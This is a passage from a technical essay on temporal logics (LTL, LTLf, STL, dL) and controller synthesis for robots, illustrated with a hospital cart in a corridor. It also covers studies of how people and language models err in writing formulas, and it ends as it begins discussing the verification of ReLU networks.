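LTL describes infinite traces, but a task such as a single delivery ends. Bauer and Haslum point out in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that a finite plan produces only a finite trace, so planners need another way to evaluate the formulas. They often repeat the last state forever, as Alpern and Schneider did. *LTLf*, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi described in 2013, uses the same operators but evaluates them on the finite trace itself. "Always" then means "until the trace ends", and "eventually" means "before it ends".

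This can make formulas much shorter. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, imagine a philosopher who has to eat her ice cream before it melts. The cart has a similar problem if it must complete every order before its shift ends. If the trace ends with the shift, the LTLf formula is simply □(order → ◇delivered). LTL needs an extra statement, *over*, to mark the end of the shift:

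¬over ∧ ◇over ∧ □(over → □over) ∧ □(over ∨ (order → ◇(delivered ∧ ¬over))).

The first three parts mean that the shift is not over at the start, ends at some point and stays ended. The last part is the requirement.

A formula can change its meaning when an engineer moves it from LTL to LTLf, which uses finite traces. In LTL, □◇dock means that the cart is at the dock again and again. In LTLf, it means only that the cart finishes at the dock, because ◇dock is true at the last step only if the cart is there then, and in that case ◇dock is also true at every earlier step. The formula ◇□dock has the same meaning in LTLf. "Next" changes as well, because ○p is false at the last step whatever p is.

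LTLf suits planning and training runs of fixed length, but is a poor choice for monitoring a system that is still running. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that in such cases only the observation is finite, while the behaviour goes on. If a monitor has seen ten minutes of a delivery and the cart hasn't arrived, ◇dock is false under LTLf, though the cart may arrive a minute later. Finite traces also don't make the logic computationally easier in the worst case. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for LTLf, as *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes, and the same is true of LTL. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length, which here is the length of the formula.

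### Deadlines and margins

Neither logic can directly express "stay at least half a metre from people" or "stop within two seconds". *Signal temporal logic* (STL) can, because its basic statements compare measured quantities with numbers and its operators have time bounds. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) gives its grammar as

φ ::= true | π | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ,

where π is a condition on the signals at one moment, such as d ≥ 0.5 for a distance d in metres. The formula ◇[a,b]φ holds at time t if φ holds at some time between t + a and t + b, and □[a,b]φ holds if φ holds throughout that interval. With times in seconds, "whenever a person is within 2 metres during the next hour, the cart slows to at most 0.1 metres per second within two seconds" becomes

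□[0,3600](d ≤ 2 → ◇[0,2] v ≤ 0.1).

STL also has a quantitative meaning, *robustness*, which measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. The calculation follows the formula's structure:

- For d ≥ c, robustness is d − c; for d ≤ c, it is c − d.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, and "eventually" the largest.
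- For "φ until ψ", take each moment in the interval at which ψ might end the wait. Find the smallest of ψ's value at that moment and φ's values up to it, then take the largest result over all these moments.

Suppose the distances to a person at three successive moments are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 metres. For "distance always at least 0.5 m", the margins are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the robustness is 0.1, the smallest margin. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it doesn't. The size of the value is the measurement error that the result can tolerate. Here, if every measurement is wrong by less than 0.1 metres, the cart still kept its distance at all three moments.

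That does not cover the time between measurements. If they are one second apart and the distance can change by 1 metre per second, it may have fallen to 0.15 metres between the second and third. Robustness also depends only on the worst moment, so a cart that stays 0.6 metres away gets the same 0.1. The units can matter as well. Suppose the formula also requires a battery charge of at least 15 per cent, and the charge is 18. The margins are 0.1 metres and 3 percentage points, so the robustness is 0.1, the distance margin. If the engineer measures distance in centimetres, the margins are 10 and 3, and the robustness is 3, the battery margin.

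Robustness is still very useful for testing. A program can search for situations that lower its value until it becomes negative, instead of trying random situations and recording passes and failures.

### Programs with differential equations

STL describes signals but not the machine that produces them. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL) puts the controller, the physics and the requirement into one formula. For a program α, [α]φ is true in a state when φ holds after every run of α from that state, and ⟨α⟩φ is true when φ holds after at least one run (Platzer, 2019, *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*).

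In these programs, α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs either one, and α* repeats α any number of times. The test ?C lets a run continue only if C is true. A differential equation such as x′ = −v lets x change continuously, for any length of time unless the program sets a limit. The symbol x′ means the rate at which x changes, not its next value.

Suppose the cart is x metres from the stopping line at speed v and can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. It makes a new choice at least every half second. Its safety formula is

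φ → [(((?C; a := 1) ∪ a := −1); motion)*] x ≥ 0,

where *motion* stands for x′ = −v and v′ = a, running for at most half a second and only while v ≥ 0. The formula means that if the cart starts in a state satisfying φ, it never crosses the line. A run can stop at any moment, so "after every run" covers every moment along the way. The formula also leaves open how the cart chooses between accelerating and braking. If it is true, it covers any controller that accelerates only when C holds, including a neural network.

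The difficult part is finding C. It must require x to be more than the current braking distance, because the cart may accelerate for another half second before it brakes. At 1 metre per second, the cart can stop within half a metre. If it first accelerates for half a second, it covers 0.625 metres, reaches 1.5 metres per second, and then needs another 1.125 metres to stop. C must therefore require x to be at least 1.75 metres when the cart is moving at 1 metre per second. Engineers discover such conditions while trying to prove the formula, and Platzer considers them the most valuable result besides the proof itself.

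He associates [α]φ with safety and ⟨α⟩φ with liveness, but the second is weaker than liveness as Alpern and Schneider define it. ⟨α⟩dock means only that some run of α ends at the dock. If the program also includes the person's movements, that may be a run in which the person steps aside, whereas a guarantee would have to hold whatever the person does.

### Requirements that conflict

None of these languages helps when no behaviour can meet every requirement. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a gap of 1 metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a driverless car may have to break one of these rules to get past.

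Suppose the car can either stay in its lane with a gap of 0.6 metres or keep the full gap by going 0.4 metres over the line. It could obey both rules by waiting behind the parked vehicle forever, so the rules conflict only because the car must also reach its destination.

One solution is to give each violation a penalty and choose the behaviour with the lowest total. If the penalties are 5 points per metre of missing gap, 3 per metre over the line and 10 for not getting past, squeezing through totals 2 points, crossing the line 1.2 and waiting 10, so the car crosses the line. If the penalty for crossing is 6 points per metre instead, crossing totals 2.4 and the car squeezes through. The engineer has to justify these numbers, and enough small benefits can outweigh a serious harm when everything is added together.

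A *rulebook*, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, ranks the rules instead. Each rule assigns every trace a violation score. One trace is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. STL can supply the scores, since "gap always at least 1 m" has a robustness of −0.4 if the car squeezes through. The ranking then decides what the car does:

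| Ranking, highest first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Gap, getting past, line | Crosses the line |
| Line, getting past, gap | Squeezes through |
| Gap, line, getting past | Waits forever |

The engineer may also leave some rules unranked. If getting past comes first and the other two rules aren't ranked against each other, either way of passing is acceptable.

Ranking goals avoids arbitrary exchange rates between them, but it can be too rigid. If keeping the gap ranks above everything else, a car would take an hour's detour rather than fall a centimetre short of it. Neither method determines who chooses the ranking or the weights, which was the problem in Harel and colleagues' example, where a factory owner and a vehicle manufacturer disagreed about a stop sign.

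### What each language leaves out

The basic forms of these languages have no operators for probability or for what an agent knows, so researchers have added them:

| Language | Time | Quantity | Probability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL, GR(1) | Order of steps, without end | Only through statements such as "battery low" | No | No |
| LTLf | Order of steps, up to the last | As in LTL | No | No |
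| STL | Intervals | Thresholds and margins | No | No |
| dL | Continuous | Arithmetic on real numbers | No | No |
| Probabilistic reachability with cost limits | Deadlines | Accumulated cost | Yes | No |
| Temporal logic with belief operators | Order of steps | As in LTL | No | Yes, as belief |

*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) uses a requirement that combines probability, time and cost. A robot finds a fallen person during an evacuation and can either ask a survivor to help, who may refuse, or call one of the few professional rescuers. The requirement is P(◇G ∧ cost ≤ B) ≥ p, which means that with probability at least p, the robot reaches a state in G, where the person has received help, at a cost of no more than B. The robot uses the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that meet this requirement. For the cart, such a requirement might be to reach the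 dock using at most 5 per cent of its battery, with probability at least 0.95. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimated refusal rate.

The last row describes the logic that Dennis and colleagues used to check their agents. Other extensions concern ability. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with *strategic* logics, whose formulas state what a group of agents can bring about together. Unlike ⟨α⟩dock, these formulas can distinguish "the cart can reach the dock whatever the lift does" from "the cart and the lift can manage it together".

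### Do people get the formulas right?

A formula can be exact and still mean something its author did not intend. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist introducing LTL in a talk made a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic. They tested students who had learned LTL and researchers who had used it. When translating short English sentences into LTL, the students got 47 per cent wrong and the researchers 28 per cent. When translating from LTL into English, the students got 23 or 24 per cent wrong, depending on the year, and the researchers 15 per cent.

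The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". If an engineer writes "person ahead → ○stopped" without □ ("always") in front, the formula only requires the cart to stop for a person who is ahead at the first step. Many people also misread "until". The formula p U q requires q to happen eventually, but 9 of 11 students in one group thought it could be true even if q never happens. An engineer who writes "wait U clear" for "wait until the path is clear" therefore also requires the path to clear, which the cart can't guarantee.

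In the later study of finite traces by Greenman and colleagues, participants at a research symposium on LTLf got 34 per cent of their written formulas wrong. Students on a course about the logic did better, getting 21 to 25 per cent wrong, though the symposium participants answered only a random selection of the questions, many of them in a 15-minute slot. Students new to temporal logic, who wrote formulas in ordinary LTL, got about two thirds wrong.

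Checking somebody else's specification is also hard. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether given STL requirements would ensure that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped, but rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

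In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, with and without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, higher than in the earlier study, but the groups did not differ significantly, so the training does not explain the increase. These results weaken a common argument for formal specifications, that people can read them and check what a robot will do. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such a claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

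### Translating from English

Language models could write the formulas instead of people. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked the resulting 450 formulas by hand. The success rate on a single attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2.

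The models correctly translated one requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions, only 17 per cent of the time. They tended to write that the override is permitted when neither condition holds, which does not forbid it when one does. The same mistake turns "carts may enter the ward except at mealtimes" into □(¬mealtime → allowed), which can hold even if carts are allowed in at mealtimes. The correct prohibition is □(mealtime → ¬allowed).

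These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 requirements. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 897 randomly generated formulas, each with several English versions. A translation counted as correct if a program found it equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 68 to 69 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 63 to 67 per cent, and accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. Random formulas are probably stranger than most that engineers need. Some of the English was also faulty, and the researchers corrected 29 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points. Developers replace models quickly, so the kinds of error will probably stay relevant longer than the scores.

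Matching the words to a particular machine is a separate difficulty. For the cart, "the loading bay" might have to become *dock*. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier translator, NL2TL, got the logical form right in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, but only 46 to 60 per cent were right when each statement also had to refer to the correct item in the system. Translation was by far the weakest step in Bayat and colleagues' robot example, where the statements referred to coloured regions on a map. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48 per cent of the instructions correctly. Of the correct translations that their software could handle, 97 per cent yielded a controller, and every one of those controllers met its formula.

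Translating into STL allows more errors because the translator must also get the thresholds, units and time intervals right, as *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out. Producing valid syntax is largely a solved problem. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricted a small model's output to the grammar of LTL and showed it relevant examples, which raised the share of valid formulas from 10 to about 93 per cent, but the share with the right meaning rose from 7 to only about 40 per cent. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace free text generation with a series of questions that have fixed answers, so that a robot with little computing power can do the translation itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found none with an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks.

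Somebody therefore has to check the formula. Bayat and colleagues' software translates it back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it before computing a controller. One advantage is that users read a specification instead of writing one, and Greenman and colleagues' participants were better at reading formulas than at writing them. But Siu and colleagues' participants approved too many faulty specifications even when they saw them in English, and Bayat and colleagues have not yet tested how well users catch mistakes.

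Example traces may work better. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool, STL Debugger, that generates examples from a formula so that the person who wrote it can compare them with what they intended. The researchers had backgrounds in logic but still needed the tool to get their formulas for dangerous driving situations right. For the faulty mealtime formula, such a tool could produce an example that satisfies the formula even though a cart drives through the ward at lunch, a mistake a nurse could spot without reading any logic.

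## Can a correct controller be computed from its specification?

An engineer can have a program compute a controller from its specification, instead of writing the controller and then verifying it. Computer scientists call this *synthesis*. It is appealing partly because decision logic is hard to write by hand. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how the part of a driverless car that chooses manoeuvres may begin as a state machine with fewer than five states. After engineers add fixes for special cases found in testing, it may consist of three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which are almost impossible to analyse or debug.

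A synthesis program searches for a *strategy*, a rule that chooses the agent's next action from what the agent has observed so far. The specification is *realisable* if some strategy meets it whatever the environment does. Otherwise, the program reports that no such strategy exists, which is useful to know before trying to write one.

### A game in the corridor

Synthesis treats the agent and the environment as two players in a game. A strategy that gets a hospital cart past a person determined to stop it also works when the person is just walking down the corridor.

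The corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The cart starts in cell 0 and the dock is cell 3. In each turn the person moves first and may enter or leave cell 2, but can't enter it while the cart is there. The cart detects whether the person is in cell 2, then waits or moves one cell in either direction. It must never drive into the person.

Each state of the game records the cart's cell and whether cell 2 is free of people or blocked when the cart has to choose. Of the eight possible states, (2, blocked) is bad because it is a collision.

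The basic operation is the *controllable predecessor*. For a set S of states, CPre(S) contains every state in which some action of the agent leads into S however the environment responds:

CPre(S) = {q : for some agent action y, every environment response x leads from q into S}.

Let T be the target states and B the bad ones. To find the states from which the cart can force its way into T without passing through B, start with T and keep adding states:

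W₀ = T, Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ (CPre(Wᵢ) without B).

The number of states is finite, so at some point a round adds nothing, and the set at that point is the *winning region*. For the corridor, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| W₀ | (3, free), (3, blocked) | The cart is at the dock |
| W₁ | (2, free) | The cart drives to the dock, and the person's next move makes no difference |
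| W₂ | (1, free) | The cart drives into cell 2, which the person then can't enter |
| W₃ | None | |

The person moves first, so the game begins in (0, free) or (0, blocked), and neither is in the winning region. From (0, free) the cart can drive to cell 1, but the person may then step into cell 2. From (1, blocked) the cart can only wait or back away. A person who enters cell 2 early and never leaves defeats every strategy, so the cart cannot guarantee that it will reach the dock. But if the cart ever has its turn in cell 1 while cell 2 is free, it can reach the dock whatever the person does.

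For safety alone, the calculation starts with all the states that aren't bad and repeatedly removes any from which the cart can't be sure of staying in the set. Here it removes nothing, because waiting is always safe. The cart can therefore guarantee safety from all seven states that aren't bad, but arrival from only four of them.

The result depends on the order of moves. If the cart and the person moved simultaneously, the person could step into cell 2 just as the cart did, and (1, free) would no longer be in the winning region. Theorists distinguish controllers that can respond to the environment's current move from those that can respond only to earlier ones. If a cart's camera images arrive half a second late, a strategy computed for the first kind of controller is not guaranteed to work on that cart.

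### Assuming that the cell becomes free

We can add the assumption □◇free, which means that cell 2 is free at infinitely many of the cart's turns. The cart then wins if it reaches the dock or if the assumption fails, which happens when the person eventually stays in cell 2 forever. The cart may therefore wait in a blocked state, as long as it is in a winning position whenever the person leaves.

The next step takes the winning region W found above and finds the largest set X of blocked states in which some action of the cart is certain to lead to W or back into X. X contains (1, blocked), because waiting there leads either to (1, free), which is in W, or back to (1, blocked). It also contains (0, blocked), because driving to cell 1 leads to one of those same two states. Both states are added to W. In the next round (0, free) joins them, since driving to cell 1 now leads to a winning state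 whatever the person does. The winning region then contains all seven states, and the strategy is to drive to cell 1, wait until cell 2 is free, and go through it to the dock.

The cart can't win vacuously, as it did earlier by trapping a person in a dead end, because it can't keep anyone in cell 2. The teleo-reactive program needed the assumption that every clear spell lasts long enough for the cart to advance by a fixed amount. The model here already includes that condition, because it lets the cart cross into the next cell within one turn, so the assumption used here only looks weaker.

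Solvers for GR(1), the restricted form of LTL that separates assumptions from guarantees, add a third loop around these two. Suppose the cart must visit both the dock and the linen store again and again. The outer loop starts with all the safe states. It removes any state from which the cart can't force a visit to the dock and end up in the remaining set, or can't do the same for the store. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The cart then pursues the two guarantees in turn.

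### The cost of computing a strategy

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner posed the synthesis problem for LTL in 1989. It is 2EXPTIME-complete, so even the best algorithm's worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly like 2^(2^n). This is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. De Giacomo and Vardi proved in 2015 that synthesis for LTLf, the version for finite traces, is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

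For LTLf, the hard step is translating the formula into a *deterministic finite automaton*, a state machine that reads a trace step by step, tracks what the formula still requires, and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton may need doubly exponentially many states. Solving the game on it then takes time proportional to its size. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worst case is rare in practice, but that building the automaton is still the bottleneck.

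GR(1) games take much less computation to solve. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar solved them in time that grows with the cube of the number of game states. But the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no statement in the specification, so 30 statements can give about a billion states. Solvers therefore usually store a set of states as a compact decision diagram and apply CPre to the whole set at once, without listing its members.

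Researchers in automated planning study nearly the same problem, which they call *fully observable nondeterministic* planning. An action may have several outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurred. A *strong plan* reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are. De Giacomo and colleagues describe synthesis as essentially strong planning for goals that concern the whole trace and not only its last state. Both can produce a table that maps states to actions, like a universal plan but limited to the states from which the agent can win.

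A *strong cyclic plan* may repeat an action until it succeeds, assuming the same unlucky outcome doesn't recur forever. The corridor has no strong plan, but "wait in cell 1 until cell 2 is free" is a strong cyclic one. The assumption is easier to accept for a gripper that sometimes drops a cup than for people, who may have reasons to stay where they are.

### Synthesis for robots

Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas applied GR(1) synthesis to mobile robots in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009). In one example, a robot moves through a workspace of 12 regions and looks in four of them for a character called Nemo. If it sees him, it must turn on its camera and stay where it is. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search.

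This game is small, with at most 48 combinations of 12 regions, a camera that is on or off, and Nemo being visible or not. The computed strategy is a state machine that selects the region the robot enters next. A continuous feedback controller then drives the robot across the shared boundary without entering a third region. The method therefore resembles the sequential composition that Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek used for their ball-batting arm, except that a program computes the order of the controllers from a formula, and the order can depend on sensor readings.

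The guarantee covers the robot's movement only if such a feedback controller exists for every step the strategy might choose. Kress-Gazit and colleagues modelled the robot as a point that can move in any direction, and suitable controllers are known for that model. They are harder to find for a car, which can't move sideways.

### When no strategy can guarantee the goal

If the specification is unrealisable, the hospital still needs some way to get its linen. The engineer can add an environment assumption, as above, but has to find one that is true. Another option is to accept a strategy that doesn't always succeed.

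Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin introduced *best-effort* strategies in 2021. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other dominates it. A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no strategy can guarantee the goal, and computing one is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. If the goal can be guaranteed, the best-effort strategies are the ones that guarantee it.

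In the corridor without the assumption, staying in cell 0 forever is not best-effort, because it never succeeds, while driving to cell 1 and waiting there succeeds against some people. But there may be several best-effort strategies. The cart could instead wait in cell 1 for ten turns and then back off briefly to let the person out. This works if the person leaves only when the cart gives way. Steady waiting works if the person clears cell 2 only once, at the moment when a cart following the other strategy would have backed off. Neither strategy dominates the other, so the definition doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

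Best effort can also be dangerous. Suppose both sides move simultaneously and the goal is to reach the dock without a collision. The cart is certain to fail if it never enters cell 2, but if it does enter, it succeeds as long as the person happens to stay out. Every best-effort strategy therefore risks hitting the person. To prevent this, the engineer has to make safety a separate requirement that the strategy must guarantee, and apply best effort only to the delivery.

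A specification often consists of several objectives, and the agent may be able to guarantee some of them even if it can't guarantee all. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective a value and defines three ways of maximizing the value achieved. The paper's example is a robot with five rooms to visit. One path leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch, controlled by the environment, that determines whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

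- *Max-guarantee* synthesis commits in advance to the most valuable set of objectives that the robot can be sure of. The robot goes to Room 1, because that is the only room it can promise to visit.
- *Max-observation* synthesis maximises the value that the robot is sure to collect, without fixing which objectives provide it. The robot takes the path with the switch and visits two rooms.
- *Incremental* max-observation synthesis also takes advantage of good luck. If the robot reaches Room 2 and could go on to either Room 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5, it chooses the second option and visits three rooms in all.

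All three use the same iteration as the corridor game. The program builds an automaton for each objective and combines them, so that each state of the combined game records which objectives the trace so far satisfies. For max-guarantee synthesis, the program tries sets of objectives in order of decreasing value until it finds one that the agent can force. For max-observation synthesis, the target is every state where the satisfied objectives are worth at least v, and the program looks for the highest v for which the agent can force the game into the target.

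Cao and colleagues tested max-guarantee and max-observation synthesis on 1,145 unrealisable specifications from an annual synthesis competition, splitting each into 2 to 50 objectives. With a limit of 300 seconds on a laptop, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 of them, and the three versions of max-observation synthesis each solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation synthesis is slower on many problems because its targets are complicated. For example, the target for satisfying 16 objectives out of 20 has to include all 4,845 ways of doing so.

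Max-observation synthesis secured a higher value than max-guarantee synthesis in only 16 cases. The difference may matter more for robots, since these specifications come from a solver competition and were not written as lists of desirable goals for an agent.

An objective such as "never touch anyone" should not be traded off against others. An engineer can require the strategy to guarantee a chosen subset of objectives and maximise the value of the rest. The program also checks whether the agent can meet those guarantees.

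### Goals that arrive during operation

Ordinary synthesis assumes that the goal is fully specified before the agent starts, but the cart may be halfway through a delivery when a nurse asks for a drip stand. It can't compute a strategy for both goals from scratch, because if the first goal was to visit the linen store and then the dock, and the cart has already been to the store, the new strategy would send it back there.

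De Giacomo and colleagues therefore require the new strategy to satisfy the old goal on the whole trace, including the part that has already happened, and the new goal from the present on. Their algorithm stores an automaton for each goal and updates its current state after every step. When a goal arrives, the algorithm builds an automaton only for that goal, combines it with the stored ones in their current states, and solves the resulting game. The worst-case complexity is still doubly exponential in the size of the goals, but only polynomial in the length of the history.

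They compared this with a method that rewrites each old formula into what remains to be satisfied, and builds a new automaton for all the goals together. On four kinds of problem with 1,230 goals in total, and a limit of one hour per problem instance, the first method added 892 goals and the second added 692. For a problem about watering a single plant, the first method took 9 seconds on average to add a goal, and the second took 155.

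The program could not add every goal in some tests. One task was to drive a car to a series of locations in a fixed order, with the risk of flat tyres on the way. With up to four locations the program added all 30 goals, but with ten it added only 12 before the laptop ran out of memory. For a nine-bit binary counter it couldn't add even the first goal, because it ran out of time while building the automaton.

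The faster method took 4 to 42 seconds on average to add a goal, depending on the problem. A cart can't stop responding to its surroundings for that long, and if it continues with its old strategy, it may pass the last point from which it could have achieved both goals. Gat described the same difficulty in early robots. The simplest solution is for the cart to wait somewhere safe, provided that waiting doesn't endanger either goal.

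If the new goal conflicts with the old ones, the algorithm detects the conflict but doesn't determine which goals to drop. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest ranking the goals and keeping the highest-ranked ones that the agent can achieve together. Detecting the conflict is itself an advantage over typical BDI programs, which can adopt two intentions without checking that any strategy achieves both.

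### What the agent cannot see

So far the cart has always seen whether cell 2 is free. Suppose a closed door now hides the cell. The cart can't tell (1, free) from (1, blocked), so it has to choose the same action in both. Driving forward may cause a collision, and waiting makes no progress. The assumption that cell 2 is free again and again no longer helps, because the cart never learns when the cell is free.

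When an agent can't tell exactly which state it is in, a program can play the game on *belief states*, the sets of states the agent might be in. An action is acceptable only if it works from every state in the set. Seven states can form 127 non-empty sets, so this step can add another exponential to the running time.

*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids that extra growth by representing a belief state as a single formula. The formula uses "and" to join what the specification would still require under each possible value of the hidden inputs. Many different belief states lead to logically equivalent formulas, which the paper's program can merge. The worst case therefore stays doubly exponential, whereas an earlier implementation could be triply exponential. The program also solves the game while it builds the automaton, and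 can stop as soon as it finds a winning strategy.

The new method was between 28 and 127 times as fast as the better of two earlier tools on three families of problems that other researchers designed with hidden information. On four families of two-player games in which Alon and colleagues hid half of the environment's variables at random, it was between 5 and about 7,900 times as fast. Each run had a limit of 90 seconds. Most of the improvement comes from the new representation, since solving the game during construction was only 1.2 to 16.5 times as fast as building the whole automaton first.

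This kind of hidden information is simpler than what a robot gets from a camera. The model divides inputs into those the agent sees perfectly and those it doesn't see at all. A detector that usually recognises people but sometimes mistakes a coat for a person fits neither category. An engineer can model the person's true position as hidden and the detector's output as visible, but then has to specify how the two may differ. If the specification allows any error at any time, the cart can never safely enter cell 2.

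### Goals on infinite traces

Requirements such as "never collide" should hold for as long as the cart runs. Synthesis for full LTL handles them but needs more complicated automata and games. *LTLf+* is a recent attempt to keep the simpler machinery of finite traces. It takes an LTLf formula Φ and specifies which finite beginnings of an infinite trace must satisfy it: all of them (∀Φ), at least one (∃Φ), infinitely many (∀∃Φ), or all but finitely many (∃∀Φ). Combined with "and", "or" and "not", these forms can express exactly the same properties as LTL.

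*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on formulas that use only the first two forms. "Never collide, and eventually reach the dock" is such a formula, since every beginning must be free of collisions and at least one must end at the dock. These formulas make up 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications. They do not cover a cart that must make rounds, because "reach the dock again and again" needs the third form.

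Within it, any group of automaton states among which a trace can circulate forever is either entirely good or entirely bad. A solver can therefore start with the groups that a trace can never leave and work backwards. The agent wins from a good group by staying there forever or by reaching a state that the solver has already marked as winning, and from a bad group only by reaching such a state. Solving the game this way takes time proportional to its size, although building the automaton is still doubly exponential in the worst case.

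De Giacomo and colleagues ran proof-of-concept tests on a laptop, with a ten-minute limit per problem, and found performance comparable to ordinary LTLf synthesis. The algorithm with the best theoretical bound wasn't easy to exploit, because their software had to convert the game into another representation to find the groups, which took most of the effort.

### From cells to a trained network

Every method in this section needs a model with finitely many states. Distance, speed and battery charge vary continuously, so an engineer has to divide their values into cells and decide which cells the machine can reach from which others. This finite model is called an *abstraction*, and a strategy computed from it is correct only for the abstraction. For the strategy to work on the physical machine, the machine must be able to carry out each step.

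Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example of how that can fail. In one driverless car, a planner generated the path, a safety system braked hard if the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and the steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. Each part was reasonable by itself, but when the car had to accelerate from a low speed into a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, it couldn't steer fast enough and headed towards the barrier. The safety system slowed it down, which tightened the limit on steering, and the car could get stuck, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. No synthesis program would have found this problem using a model where "turn the corner" is a single step that always succeeds.

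Synthesis also produces a table or a state machine rather than a neural network. Engineers can use this output to restrict what a network does, for example as the basis of a shield that blocks unsafe actions. A trained network already determines the action, so checking it means replacing "some agent action" in the definition of CPre with the network's action, which may differ between points in the same cell.

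For example, the cart's learned controller halves its distance to the stopping line at every step. If an engineer divides the distance into cells one metre wide, a cart in the cell from 0 to 1 metre stays in that cell, because its next distance is below half a metre. In the abstraction it could stay there forever, so the engineer can't prove that it ever gets within 0.1 metres, although it does. With boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 metres, each cell above 0.1 metres leads exactly into the next one down. The engineer can then use the abstraction to prove that a cart starting anywhere up to 1.6 metres away gets within 0.1 metres in at most four steps.

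Those boundaries are easy to choose because the network has only one neuron and clearly halves its input. Nobody can tell by inspection where a network with thousands of neurons will send a whole cell, and dividing each of six quantities into 100 intervals gives 10¹² cells to consider. Testing one point in each cell wouldn't be enough, because the network may behave differently at a neighbouring point. To verify such a controller, an engineer needs a way to bound its output over infinitely many inputs at once.

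## How is a learned controller verified over a limited time?

A program can analyze infinitely many inputs at once because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network's output is a linear function of its input.

Suppose training had given the cart a controller with two neurons instead of one:

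u = 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2).

Within 2 metres of the stopping line, the second neuron is inactive and the cart halves its distance at each step. Further away, both neurons are active and u = 0.5x − 0.5(x − 2) = 1, so the cart moves 1 metre per step. To prove that the cart never moves more than 1 metre in a step that starts between 1 and 3 metres from the line, we check each linear piece of the controller. There are only two pieces, because the first neuron is active throughout this range. From 1 to 2 metres, u is 0.5x, which is at most 1, and from 2 to 3 metres it is exactly 1.

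### Exact search and its cost

In a larger network, each combination of active and inactive neurons gives a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Computers solve each one quickly, but n neurons have up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Most combinations can't occur for any input, but the verifier has to determine which ones can.

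There is probably no fast method that can verify every neural network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

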